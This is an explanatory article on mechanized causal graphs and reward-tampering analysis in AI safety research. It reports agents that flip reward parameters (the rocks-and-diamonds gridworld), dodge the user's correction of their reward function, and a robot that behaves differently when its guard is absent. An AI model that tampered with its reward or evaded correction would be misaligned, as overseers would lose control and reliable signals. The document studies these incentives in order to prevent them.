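# Mechanized causal graphs: separating the training process from the learned policy in the analysis of reward tampering

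## Influence diagrams and reward tampering

A mechanized causal graph is a diagram of causes and effects in which every variable has a second node for the rule that produces it. AI safety researchers use these graphs to study systems that learn, because the second nodes can show that the rule for turning observations into actions is a product of training.

Mechanized causal graphs can be used to analyze reward tampering. Engineers train many AI systems with a numerical reward for good performance, and a system may be able to get more reward by interfering with whatever computes the reward than by doing its task. The incentive to interfere could belong to the training process, the trained system, or both. The influence diagram, an older tool for such questions, has a single node where it would need separate ones to distinguish these possibilities.

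### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecture that may go online. Whether the lecture is online (L) affects attendance (A), and attendance affects test performance (T). L also has an arrow directly to T, for instance because a recording helps with revision.

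The arrows show only which variables may depend on which. A structural causal model also specifies how they depend on each other, by giving each variable a function that computes its value from its parents in the graph and its own random term. All randomness comes from these terms. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that every student attends when the lecture is not online and 40% attend when it is. Suppose also that the test score is 50 points, plus 30 for attending and 10 if the lecture is online. Without an upload, the average score is 80.

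An intervention, written do(L = 1), replaces the function that normally sets L with the constant 1 and leaves every other function unchanged. Attendance then falls to 40%, and the average score is 50 + 12 + 10 = 72. This differs from looking up past weeks when the lecture was online. If lecturers upload mainly when flu is going around, scores in those weeks will be low partly because of the flu. Under the intervention, L no longer depends on its usual causes, so the flu doesn't distort the comparison.

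We can use the same model to separate the upload's direct effect from its effect through attendance. If attendance were as low as an upload would make it, but the lecture were not online, the score would be 50 + 12 = 62. The upload therefore lowers the score by 18 points through attendance and raises it by 10 points directly.

### Decisions, utilities and control incentives

An influence diagram is a causal graph with three types of node. Square decision nodes represent choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes represent what the decision-maker is trying to maximize, and round chance nodes represent everything else. Arrows into a decision, usually dotted, show what information is available when the choice is made. A decision node starts without a function. The decision-maker supplies one, called a policy, which maps the available information to a choice. This turns the diagram into an ordinary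 structural causal model. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives higher expected utility. If the lecturer decides about L and cares only about test scores, the optimal policy given the numbers above is not to upload.

What does such a decision-maker have an incentive to control? An earlier definition counted any variable whose manipulation would raise utility. Carey and colleagues object that a chess program would then always have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no means of bringing it about. Their own definition requires both influence over the variable and an effect of the variable on utility. Take an optimal policy, a situation c that can arise under it, and some alternative decision d. Let U(X_d) be the utility that would result if the variable X took the value it would have had under d, while everything else followed the actual decision. The agent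 has a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some c and d give

E[U(X_d) | c] ≠ E[U | c].

For attendance, this means comparing 62 with 80, so the lecturer has a control incentive on attendance. The lecturer would also like to reduce student illness, which affects attendance, but uploading a lecture does not affect students' health, so there is no control incentive on illness.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) uses the longer name "instrumental control incentive". *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains the idea by splitting the agent's decision into two copies, one that acts on the world only through X and one that acts through every other channel. The incentive exists if the copy that acts through X affects utility.

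Influence diagrams are useful because they let us check for an incentive without any numbers. Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, the incentive is absent whatever the functions are. A path shows only that some set of functions fitting the diagram would produce the incentive. The actual functions may not, since a variable can ignore one of its parents.

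### Reinforcement learning and reward models

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. At step t, the agent takes an action A_t in state S_t, and the next state depends on both. The agent receives a reward R_t in each state and aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards. In modern systems, the policy that selects its actions is usually a neural network, whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights. During training, an optimization algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The developers may continue training while the system is in use, or they may stop and run the network with fixed weights. A fixed policy still reacts to what it observes, but reward no longer changes it.

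In a board game, a few lines of code can check who won and assign the reward. Nobody knows how to write such code for a task like giving helpful answers, so developers collect human judgments of the system's outputs and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. Its predictions then serve as the reward.

### Rocks and diamonds

The main study that uses influence diagrams to analyze reward tampering is *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), a revision of a 2019 paper. It reserves the term for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. An agent that finds and goes to a state that a badly written reward function scores too highly is gaming the function, not tampering with it. Tampering can target the function, for example by rewriting its code, or the function's inputs, as when a hypothetical self-driving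 car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Where people's feedback trains the reward function, an agent can also influence the users who provide that feedback, which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists as feedback tampering.

Their running example is a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from cell to cell and pushes objects. The board has rocks, diamonds and a goal area, and the intended task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to the goal area. Two parameters determine the reward the agent actually receives:

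R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The parameters are tiles on the board. Each flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on it. At the start they have the wrong values and reward rocks instead of diamonds. Another tile represents the user, and when the agent visits it, both parameters take their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The designers rely on the agent not to walk around the user and to stay off the parameter tiles.

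The agent can get more reward by breaking either condition. Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. Once the objects are in place, the highest reward per time step is as follows.

| Course of action | Θ_diamond | Θ_rock | Objects brought | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user | +1 | −1 | the diamond | 1 |
| Avoid the user | −1 | +1 | both rocks | 2 |
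| Avoid the user and step on the diamond parameter | +1 | +1 | everything | 3 |

An optimal agent of the standard kind, one that maximizes the reward it receives, sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything.

The influence diagram for this game has a column of nodes for each time step. The column for step 1 contains the state S₁, the parameters in force Θ₁, the reward R₁ and a square for the action A₁. The later columns have the same layout, except that the last has no action. In each column, arrows run from the state and the parameters to the reward. A₁ has arrows to S₂, because pushing things moves them, and to Θ₂, because stepping on a tile flips it. Another node represents the user's intended reward function and has arrows to the later parameters, because a visit to the user makes the parameters match it.

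Two short paths lead from the first action to the second reward. The agent can get reward by moving objects (A₁ → S₂ → R₂) or by changing the reward function (A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂). Since Θ₂ lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility, the criterion allows an instrumental control incentive on the reward function. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard agent "may" have tampering as an instrumental goal. They note that the agent has nothing to gain from tampering if the function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

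An experiment in a variant of the game supports the prediction. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describe a version in which the agent changes the reward by pushing a word around the board. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly learned to do this. It collected more reward than an agent built to avoid tampering, but did much worse at gathering diamonds.

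The diagrams also guide repairs, because removing a path removes the incentive. One repair is to have the agent judge all future states by its current reward function, so that A₁ is chosen to maximize reward under Θ₁ rather than Θ₂. This removes the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, but a longer path can remain. The next action, A₂, will be chosen to maximize reward under Θ₂, so an agent that accounts for this when planning can influence its own later actions by protecting its current reward function. In the gridworld, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions has no such path, so it lets the user correct the reward function and gathers diamonds. This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends only on the state of the board.

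This analysis depends on someone having labeled certain tiles as the reward function and certain behavior as a violation. Without the labels, the gridworld is a board on which some routes yield more reward than others, and Everitt and colleagues accept that nobody could identify tampering in it.

### What the decision node stands for

The square A₁ also leaves open which component is making the decision. An influence diagram assumes a decision-maker that picks a policy to maximize utility. In reinforcement learning, the optimizer fits this description most clearly, since it searches for weights that earn high reward. But the trained network moves the agent around the board, so it is natural to read the square as the network choosing where to step.

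The theorem covers a single decision, but an agent in a gridworld makes many, so the theorem does not settle which reading is right. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to extend it. The first holds every decision but one fixed. The second treats the whole policy as one large decision that determines all the smaller ones. The second looks much like what an optimizer does, but by their own account, it makes it impossible to say which of the smaller decisions an incentive belongs to.

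The ambiguity does little harm while learning continues during use, as in the setting the 2021 paper models, because the optimizer and the network operate together. It becomes pressing once the weights are fixed. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that a network's output no longer depends on the training objective after training ends. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy.

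Everitt and colleagues limit their claims accordingly. They write that their focus is "solely on outer alignment", a term they take from Hubinger and colleagues. Outer alignment is the match between the objective used in training and what the programmers want. Inner alignment is the match between that training objective and the objective the trained network pursues, if it pursues one. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate a failure of inner alignment with an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and the difference does not show until a maze has blue doors. Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP (2025), draws the contrast by cause, separating bad behavior that occurs because training rewarded it from bad behavior that was never rewarded but comes from the biases of the learning method.

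On the outer reading, the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ means that policies that step on the parameter tile score higher, so training tends to produce them. On the other reading, it means that the trained network steps on the tile to get the reward that follows. The two readings predict different behavior if someone disconnects the tile after training. A network that only acquired the habit will keep stepping on the tile, while one that steps on it to get the reward will stop once it can observe the change. The influence diagram is the same for both networks because it has a node for the action but none for the policy that produces it.

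## How mechanism nodes are added to a causal graph

Distinguishing the two networks requires a diagram with a node for the policy and arrows into that node from whatever the policy adapts to. Kenton and colleagues define such a diagram and introduce it with the example of a mouse looking for cheese.

### The mouse example

A mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Its position (X) determines whether it finds the cheese, which is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 for finding the cheese and 0 otherwise. The influence diagram is a chain, D → X → U.

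A mouse that goes right finds the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability of this is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the mouse goes left, the probability of finding the cheese is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the mouse should go right.

Now suppose someone moves the cheese, so that q = 0.1. A mouse that learns of the change switches to the left and still gets 0.7, while a mouse with a fixed rule of going right gets 0.3. The chain D → X → U describes both mice equally well.

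The mechanized graph adds three nodes, which Kenton and colleagues write with a tilde. D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice (the value of p), and Ũ is the placement of the cheese (the value of q). Arrows run from X̃ and Ũ to D̃ for the mouse that adapts, because a change in either changes its rule, but not for the mouse with the fixed rule.

The arrow Ũ → D̃ requires only that some change in q alters the rule for some setting of p. The advantage of going right over going left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is positive when p and q are on the same side of one half. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.6 therefore leaves the mouse going right. If p is exactly 0.5, the mouse's position is a coin flip whatever it chooses, so moving the cheese makes no difference. The formula also shows why the other mechanisms have to stay fixed during the comparison. If p falls to 0.25 while q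 falls to 0.1, the two changes cancel out and the mouse still goes right.

### The definition

A mechanized structural causal model is a structural causal model with equal numbers of object-level variables and mechanism variables. Object-level variables, such as D, X and U, take a value in a single run or episode. Each has exactly one mechanism variable as a parent, which determines how the object-level variable depends on its object-level parents. The model has three kinds of arrow.

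| Arrow | Runs from | Runs to | In the mouse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-level edge | an object-level variable | another object-level variable | D → X, X → U |
| Functional edge | a mechanism variable | the object-level variable it governs | D̃ → D, X̃ → X, Ũ → U |
| Mechanism edge | a mechanism variable | another mechanism variable | X̃ → D̃, Ũ → D̃ |

No edge runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism. Cycles are allowed among the mechanism edges but not among the object-level edges. Kenton and colleagues also label some mechanism edges as terminal to mark something valued for itself.

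In the gridworld of rocks and diamonds, the parameter Θ₂ is an object-level variable because it takes a value on the board during an episode. The mechanism of R₂ is the formula that turns Θ₂ and the state into reward. The mechanism of A₁ is the rule that selects it, which for a trained network is part of the policy. Disconnecting a tile from the reward changes a mechanism, unlike stepping on the tile, which changes an object-level variable.

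Kenton and colleagues define an intervention on a mechanism by imagining that the mouse is placed on the squares repeatedly and learns only from earlier episodes. A mechanism intervention is a change that holds in every episode, so the mouse has time to adapt to it. An experimenter measures D̃ by watching many episodes (strictly, infinitely many) after learning has converged. An object-level intervention changes one variable in one later episode. For example, if someone picks up the mouse and puts it in the left square, it finds the cheese with probability 0.1 in that episode, and its rule stays the same.

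Whether a rule appears to adapt can depend on how long the experimenter waits. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that a person can respond to cold by putting on a coat, whereas a species may respond by evolving thicker fur over many generations. They propose measuring the speed of adaptation by intervening on mechanisms at different timescales.

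### Where a mechanism edge comes from

The arrow X → U runs from the mouse's position to its reward, but Ũ → D̃ runs from the rule for the reward back to the rule for the choice. MacDermott and colleagues call this "backwards causality", although nothing travels back in time. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues derive such an arrow from ordinary learning. They use a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options (called arms) and receives a reward.

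The construction begins with two rounds. In round 1 the algorithm picks arm X¹ and receives reward U¹, and in round 2 it picks X² and receives U². The object-level arrows are X¹ → U¹ and X² → U². Each variable then gets a mechanism node. The policy for round 2, X̃², depends on which arm the algorithm picked in round 1 and what reward it received, so arrows run from X¹ and U¹ to X̃². The finished graph does not allow arrows from object-level variables to mechanisms, so two further steps remove them.

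The first step is to marginalize X¹ and U¹, which means averaging over their possible values and dropping them from the graph. The reward rule of round 1 affected the policy of round 2 along the path Ũ¹ → U¹ → X̃², which now becomes a direct arrow, Ũ¹ → X̃². The second step is to merge the two policies into one node, X̃, and the two reward rules into another, Ũ. Observing X̃ means observing the policy of round 2, and intervening on it means setting the policy in both rounds. The result is an ordinary mechanized graph with the object-level arrow X → U and the mechanism edge Ũ → X̃.

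As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the algorithm tries arm A first, stays with it if it gives a reward, and otherwise switches to arm B. The policy for round 2 is "pull A" with probability 0.9 if A gives a reward 90% of the time, and with probability 0.2 if it does so 20% of the time. Changing the reward rule therefore changes the policy, and the causal path runs forward in time through the reward received in round 1.

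Merging loses some information. The first-round policy also affects the second-round policy, because it determines which arm the algorithm tries. The merged graph would need an arrow from X̃ to itself to show this, which the formalism does not permit. The graph therefore describes the result of learning but not the exploration that produced it. This omission matters for tampering, because if the agent never steps on a parameter tile during training, the optimizer gets no evidence about what the tile does.

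### Earlier graphs with extra nodes

The statistician Philip Dawid had already added a second layer of nodes in 2002. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, his "parameter DAG" (a directed graph without cycles) gives each variable a parameter variable that fixes its distribution. Dawid acknowledged that the parameters could be linked to one another but did not study such links. In *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024), he argues that the cleanest causal graphs include nodes that indicate interventions. Someone sets these nodes from outside, so they are not random variables. They can represent a change to a policy, but not a policy change caused by a change in the reward.

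The missing links between decision rules appeared in work on games. Koller and Milch extended influence diagrams to several decision-makers in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001), followed by a 2003 journal article of the same title. They call a decision D′ strategically relevant to D if whoever optimizes the rule at D needs to consider the rule at D′. They also found a way to test for relevance from the graph alone, and used it to break large games into smaller ones that can be solved in sequence. But their relevance links connect only decision rules. The placement of the cheese has no such node, so the diagram cannot show its effect on the mouse. Their diagrams also describe probabilities, and the arrows need not all represent causes.

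White and Chalak's "settable systems", from 2009, come closest to the later models. Each variable that someone can intervene on has two versions: a response, which its equation determines, and a setting, which an intervention imposes. The framework covers optimization, equilibrium and learning. However, according to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), the modeler has to specify how each agent selects its action and, if a game has several equilibria, how one of them is selected. This is awkward when nobody knows these procedures, or when the modeler wants results that hold whatever the procedures are.

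### Rationality relations

Hammond and colleagues keep the links between decision rules, extend them to the whole game, and do not specify how the rules are selected. In their mechanized games, each decision D has a mechanism variable called a decision-rule variable, Π_D. Every other variable V has one called a parameter variable, Θ_V, which holds the probabilities of V's values given its parents. Mechanism edges run only into decision-rule variables. Kenton and colleagues drop this restriction so that they can model a reward that developers have fitted to data about people.

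A rationality relation then specifies how each agent chooses its decision rule. For every setting of the other mechanisms that the choice depends on, it lists one or more rules the agent might adopt. The most common relation is best response, which lists every rule that maximizes the agent's expected utility given the other mechanisms. There can be more than one because rules can tie, as left and right do for the mouse when p = 0.5.

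Other relations describe less capable agents. One might list every rule whose expected utility is within a small amount of the maximum, and another might have the agent act at random. For a trained network, the relation could list the policies that a particular training process might return, whether or not they are optimal.

### Which mechanism edges exist

Hammond and colleagues illustrate their method with a hiring game based on economist Michael Spence's model. A worker is hard-working or lazy (T) and decides whether to go to university (E). The firm's automated hiring system has access to the worker's education but not their temperament, and decides whether to offer a job (H). The worker gains 5 from a job offer. Going to university reduces the payoff by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting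 a hard worker.

Temperament has arrows to the worker's education choice E and to both utilities, U_worker and U_firm. E has arrows to the hiring decision H and to U_worker, and H has arrows to both utilities.

We can use d-separation to test whether the best hiring rule depends on the worker's rule for going to university. D-separation is a standard way to read off a graph whether learning about one variable could tell us anything about another. Information flows along a path unless something blocks it. In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, knowing B blocks the path. In a collider A → B ← C, the path is already blocked, and knowing B (or something that B affects) opens it. For example, a sprinkler and rain are unrelated causes of wet grass, but if we know the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely.

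The test starts from the graph with all its mechanism nodes but no mechanism edges. For an agent that plays a best response, a mechanism M has an edge into the rule for D if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. Given D and the information available at D, an open path connects M to one of the agent's utilities downstream of D.
2. Given nothing, an open path connects M to the information available at D.

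To test the worker's rule Π_E against the hiring rule Π_H, we take E and H as given and look for an open path from Π_E to U_firm. The path Π_E → E ← T → U_firm is open because the collider at E is given and the fork at T is not, since the hiring system does not observe temperament. The first condition therefore holds, and the edge Π_E → Π_H exists. This edge reflects the fact that what a degree reveals about an applicant's temperament depends on who chooses to go to university. The second condition also holds, because Π_E has a direct arrow to E, which is the information available to the hiring system.

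The parameters of the worker's utility fail both conditions. Their only arrow leads to U_worker, and every path onward from there follows another incoming arrow backwards, so U_worker is a collider on every path. It blocks them all because it is not conditioned on and has no outgoing arrows. Once the worker's decision rule is known, the parameters of the worker's utility are not needed to choose the hiring system's rule. A change in the worker's payoffs can still affect hiring indirectly, by changing the worker's rule.

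The path Π_H → H → U_worker stays open when T and E are given, so the worker's best rule depends on the hiring rule. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, trace the paths from the worker's rule to the hiring rule and show how to block them. If everyone must go to university, E no longer depends on temperament or the worker's rule, and the edge Π_E → Π_H disappears.

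The second condition implies, for example, that the proportion of hard-working people in the population is relevant to the worker's rule, even though each worker already knows their own temperament. This is because a best response only has to do well on average. If everyone is hard-working, a rule with an absurd instruction for lazy workers is still a best response, because nobody ever follows that instruction. If some workers are lazy, the rule is no longer a best response. Koller and Milch's test requires a rule to be optimal in every situation, including ones that never arise, so it has only the first condition and gives no edge from the population's temperament to the worker's rule. The mechanism edges therefore depend on how we assume agents choose. Best response is arguably the closer analogy for a trained policy, since reward in training does not directly test what the policy does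 in situations that never come up.

### Cycles and multiple equilibria

The worker's rule and the hiring rule depend on each other. Because of this cycle, we can't work out one rule before the other. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of rules that are best responses to each other. Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of equilibrium when half of the workers are hard-working.

| Worker's rule | Hiring rule | Worker's expected utility |
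|---|---|---|
| Never go to university | Hire everyone without a degree, and graduates with any probability | 5 |
| Go half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | Hire all graduates and 80% of the others | 4 |
| Always go | Hire all graduates and at most 60% of the others | 3.5 |

In the second kind, a hard-working person gets 5 − 1 = 4 by going to university and 0.8 × 5 = 4 by staying away, so choosing each half the time is a best response. A lazy person would get only 3 by going, and therefore stays away.

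All three fit the same graph with the same payoffs and probabilities. A question about the worker's welfare therefore has one answer per equilibrium, and a firm prediction has to hold in every equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues use a stricter assumption for their mechanized models. They allow cycles, but assume that the equations have exactly one solution, before and after any intervention.

### Changes before and after the policy is chosen

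When a model contains agents, the effect of an intervention depends on whether they can adapt to it. A pre-policy intervention takes place before the agents choose their policies, and they know about it when they choose. In a mechanized game, it changes a mechanism variable, and its effects spread along the mechanism edges. A post-policy intervention takes place after the agents have chosen, and in the same game it changes an object-level variable. The agents' policies then stay the same, even if they no longer make sense.

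Hammond and colleagues consider a lottery that sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament. If the firm knows about the lottery before it sets its hiring rule, it can't infer anything about temperament from a degree. Hiring a random applicant is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 to the firm, and rejecting one is worth −0.5, so it hires everyone. University costs the half who go 1.5 on average and the rest nothing, so the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

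Suppose instead that the firm has already settled on the second rule in the table and doesn't hear about the lottery, so it keeps rejecting 20% of applicants without degrees. Workers who win the lottery get 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 on average, workers who lose get 0.8 × 5 = 4, and the overall average is 3.75. The half-point difference from the previous case's overall average comes entirely from whether the hiring rule could adapt.

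When the old rules stay in place, the result also depends on which equilibrium the players were in. If someone forces every worker to go to university without the firm knowing, the worker's expected utility is 5 times the probability that the firm hires a graduate under its existing rule, minus 1.5. In the first kind of equilibrium, no graduates ever applied, so that probability can be anything from 0 to 1. The worker's expected utility can therefore be anything from −1.5 to 3.5, the two endpoints that Hammond and colleagues report.

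They add that "before" and "after" refer to what agents know when they choose their rules, and need not match the order of moves in the game. The same event can therefore be pre-policy for one agent and post-policy for another. Hammond and colleagues treat each intervention as visible to all agents or to none, and Mishra and colleagues extend the theory to interventions that only some agents can see.

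One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players do not randomize. Alice and Bob serve one year each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect. If only one defects, that one goes free and the other serves five years. Normally both defect, for a total of four years. Now suppose Alice alone learns that mutual cooperation will set both of them free. In the game she sees, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Bob still sees the original game, so he defects. If Alice is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the extra reward raises the expected total to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 years, because only she could adapt to it.

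Mishra and colleagues prove that any such pattern of visibility can be turned into a sequence of simple changes. Each agent chooses a policy at the point where the game matches what that agent can see. The analyst then fixes that policy and moves on to the next change. If one agent sees a change hidden from another, the analyst can make the change, let the first agent choose, and undo the change before the second agent chooses. The two extremes are pre-policy interventions, where an agent chooses after all of the changes, and post-policy interventions, where an agent chooses before any of them. The same method could describe a system in which one network is still learning when the developers change the reward, while another already has fixed weights.

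### When a policy is drawn as an object-level node

Modelers can easily put a policy in the wrong layer of the graph. Kenton and colleagues give an example from Langlois and Everitt's *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), which is about agents whose actions a human can override. At each step, the agent chooses D_t, but what happens in the environment depends on X_t, which is either the agent's choice or the human's substitute.

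Langlois and Everitt drew the policy as a decision node in an ordinary influence diagram, with an arrow into it from the modification. The arrow was meant to show that the best policy depends on how the human overrides actions. But an arrow into a decision in an influence diagram represents information available to the agent, so a reader could conclude that the agent observes the override before choosing.

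Kenton and colleagues redraw the example with two levels. At the object level, the agent observes only the state, and its choice affects later states through X_t. At the mechanism level, X̃_t is the rule for overriding, and an arrow runs from it to the agent's decision rule D̃_t.

The two drawings can lead to opposite predictions. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a courtyard or take a longer way around. During training, a guard turns it back whenever it heads for the courtyard, so it learns to go around. The developers then fix its weights, and the guard leaves. If the robot can't tell whether the guard is there, it will keep going around, because the guard could affect its policy only through training. If it can see the guard, it may have learned to cross whenever the guard is away. The first case needs an arrow into D̃_t, and the second also needs one into D_t. With a single node for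 both the policy and the action, the two arrows look the same.

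## Discovering the graph by intervening on a system

The delivery robot's two possible graphs differ by a single arrow, and a modeler who guesses wrong will predict the wrong behavior. Kenton and colleagues propose finding the arrows by experiment. Their first algorithm turns experimental results into a mechanized graph. The second identifies the decisions and utilities in that graph to produce a game graph, which is an influence diagram that can contain several agents. The third converts a game graph back into a mechanized one.

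### Leave-one-out discovery

To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter fixes every other variable, changes W, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. The algorithm draws the arrow if and only if the distribution differs between some two values of W at some setting of the other variables. The experimenter repeats this for every ordered pair of variables, including the mechanisms. The mouse's graph has six variables, so there are 30 pairs to test.

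This is called leave-one-out discovery because the experimenter controls every variable except V. It gives the correct graph almost by definition, because an arrow from W to V means that the function for V depends on W, and when everything else is fixed, changing W can affect V only through that function. The method also works when there are cycles among the mechanisms, since fixing all the variables but one breaks every loop. The algorithm then sorts the arrows into object-level, functional and mechanism edges, and returns an error if they don't fit the definition of a mechanized graph.

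To find the edges into the mouse's decision rule, the experimenter has to let the mouse learn again under each new setting. The table shows which way the mouse goes after learning, for different values of p (the probability that it keeps its footing) and q (the probability that the cheese is on the right). Where the two directions are equally good, we can assume it goes right.

| | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
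|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75 | right | right (tie) | left |
| p = 0.5 | right (tie) | right (tie) | right (tie) |
| p = 0.25 | left | right (tie) | right |

The four corners are enough to find both mechanism edges. With p fixed at 0.75, lowering q from 0.9 to 0.1 makes the mouse go left instead of right, so there is an edge Ũ → D̃. With q fixed at 0.9, lowering p from 0.75 to 0.25 has the same effect, so there is an edge X̃ → D̃.

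### Terminal edges

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it values only the cheese for its own sake. The mouse's position matters to it only because of where the cheese is. Terminal edges mark this difference, and the experimenter finds them by cutting variables off from their effects.

The tool for this is a structural mechanism intervention. It changes the mechanism of a variable V so that V no longer depends on its object-level parents:

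P(V | parents of V, do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = P(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ)).

V can still be random under a structural mechanism intervention. Setting q to 0.5 is such an intervention on U, because the mouse then finds the cheese half the time wherever it ends up. Setting p to 0.5 is such an intervention on X, because the mouse's position then no longer depends on its choice. Like any mechanism intervention, these changes must be in place while the mouse learns.

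A mechanism edge W̃ → Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. Ṽ still responds to W̃ under some structural mechanism interventions that remove the effects of W on its children.
2. Ṽ never responds to W̃ under structural mechanism interventions that remove the effects of V on all its children.

The first condition checks that W matters for itself, and the second that V adapts because of what it brings about.

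The edge from the cheese placement, Ũ → D̃, meets both conditions. U has no children to cut off, so the first condition holds because the mouse responds to q. For the second, the experimenter cuts D off from its child X by setting p to 0.5. The middle row of the table shows that the mouse then goes right for every q.

The edge from the ice, X̃ → D̃, fails the first condition. X's only child is U, and setting q to 0.5 removes X's effect on U. The middle column shows this case, and in it the mouse goes right for every p. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains that the mouse stops adapting to the ice because the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

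The second condition excludes side effects. Suppose that mice trained on slippery ice also tremble (T), and that the trembling affects nothing. The mechanism T̃ responds to X̃ even when X has no effect on the cheese, so the edge X̃ → T̃ meets the first condition. But T̃ responds even though T has no effects to remove, so the edge fails the second condition and the algorithm does not classify trembling as a choice.

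### From terminal edges to agents

The algorithm then finds the agents from the terminal edges. For each terminal edge W̃ → Ṽ, it labels V a decision and W a utility. All remaining variables are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect, directly or through other nodes, get the same color to show that they belong to the same agent. The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, Ũ → D̃, so D is the decision, U is the utility, and X is a chance node.

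Colors matter when a system has several learning parts. In the actor-critic design, common in reinforcement learning, a critic learns to predict the reward for each action, and an actor learns to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. Kenton and colleagues model one step of such a system. The critic produces a list of predictions Q, and the actor chooses an action A, which leads to a state S and a reward R. The actor's utility Y is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction is accurate.

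Suppose a change in S̃ makes a good action lead to a bad state. The critic learns to rate the action lower, so there is an edge S̃ → Q̃. But if the experimenter holds the critic's rule fixed, the actor keeps choosing the same action, so there is no edge S̃ → Ã. The environment affects the actor's rule only through the critic's. The terminal edges are Ỹ → Ã and W̃ → Q̃. Since no path of terminal edges connects the two pairs, the algorithm identifies two agents.

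A modeler working by hand could easily miss this. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in private correspondence that it seems reasonable to draw the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its environment. In that diagram, neither the state nor the reward lies on a directed path from Q to W, so the theorem for a single decision gives no control incentive on either. Yet the system as a whole is trying to influence both. The two-agent graph avoids this wrong conclusion but does not provide the right one, because the theorem covers only one agent. Kenton and colleagues say that a notion of incentive for the joint influence of an actor and a critic would need to be developed.

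### Translating a game graph back

The reverse translation requires no experiments. The algorithm first gives every variable in a game graph a mechanism node. Then, for each decision D and each other variable V, it applies Koller and Milch's test, extended to variables that are not decisions. If the test shows that the best rule for D depends on the mechanism of V, the algorithm draws the edge Ṽ → D̃.

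The edge is terminal if V is one of the agent's utilities and a directed path runs from D to V without passing through another utility of the agent. In the mouse's game graph, X and U both pass the test, so the algorithm draws X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃, but it marks only the second edge as terminal.

### When the algorithms are correct

The main theorem states that discovery followed by the labeling of decisions and utilities returns the true game graph, provided that five assumptions hold.

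1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, linked by directed paths from decisions to utilities, and no group contains more than one agent.
2. Whatever mechanism interventions the experimenter makes, every agent plays a best response in every situation, including situations that never arise.
3. Each agent has a fixed order of preference among rules that are equally good, so it never switches between them without a reason.
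4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents through any deterministic function.

The proof first shows that the algorithms find every decision D. By assumption 1, a directed path runs from D to one of the agent's utilities, U. Assumption 5 lets the experimenter make each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the agent gets a utility of 1 if D = 1 and 0 if D = 0. By assumption 2, the agent chooses D = 1. If the experimenter then reverses the last step, so that D = 1 gives a utility of 0, the agent switches to D = 0. The rule for D therefore responds to the mechanism of U, so there is an edge from that mechanism to the rule. To check that the edge is terminal, the experimenter cuts D off from everything it affects. Every rule is then equally good, and by assumption 3 the agent won't switch.

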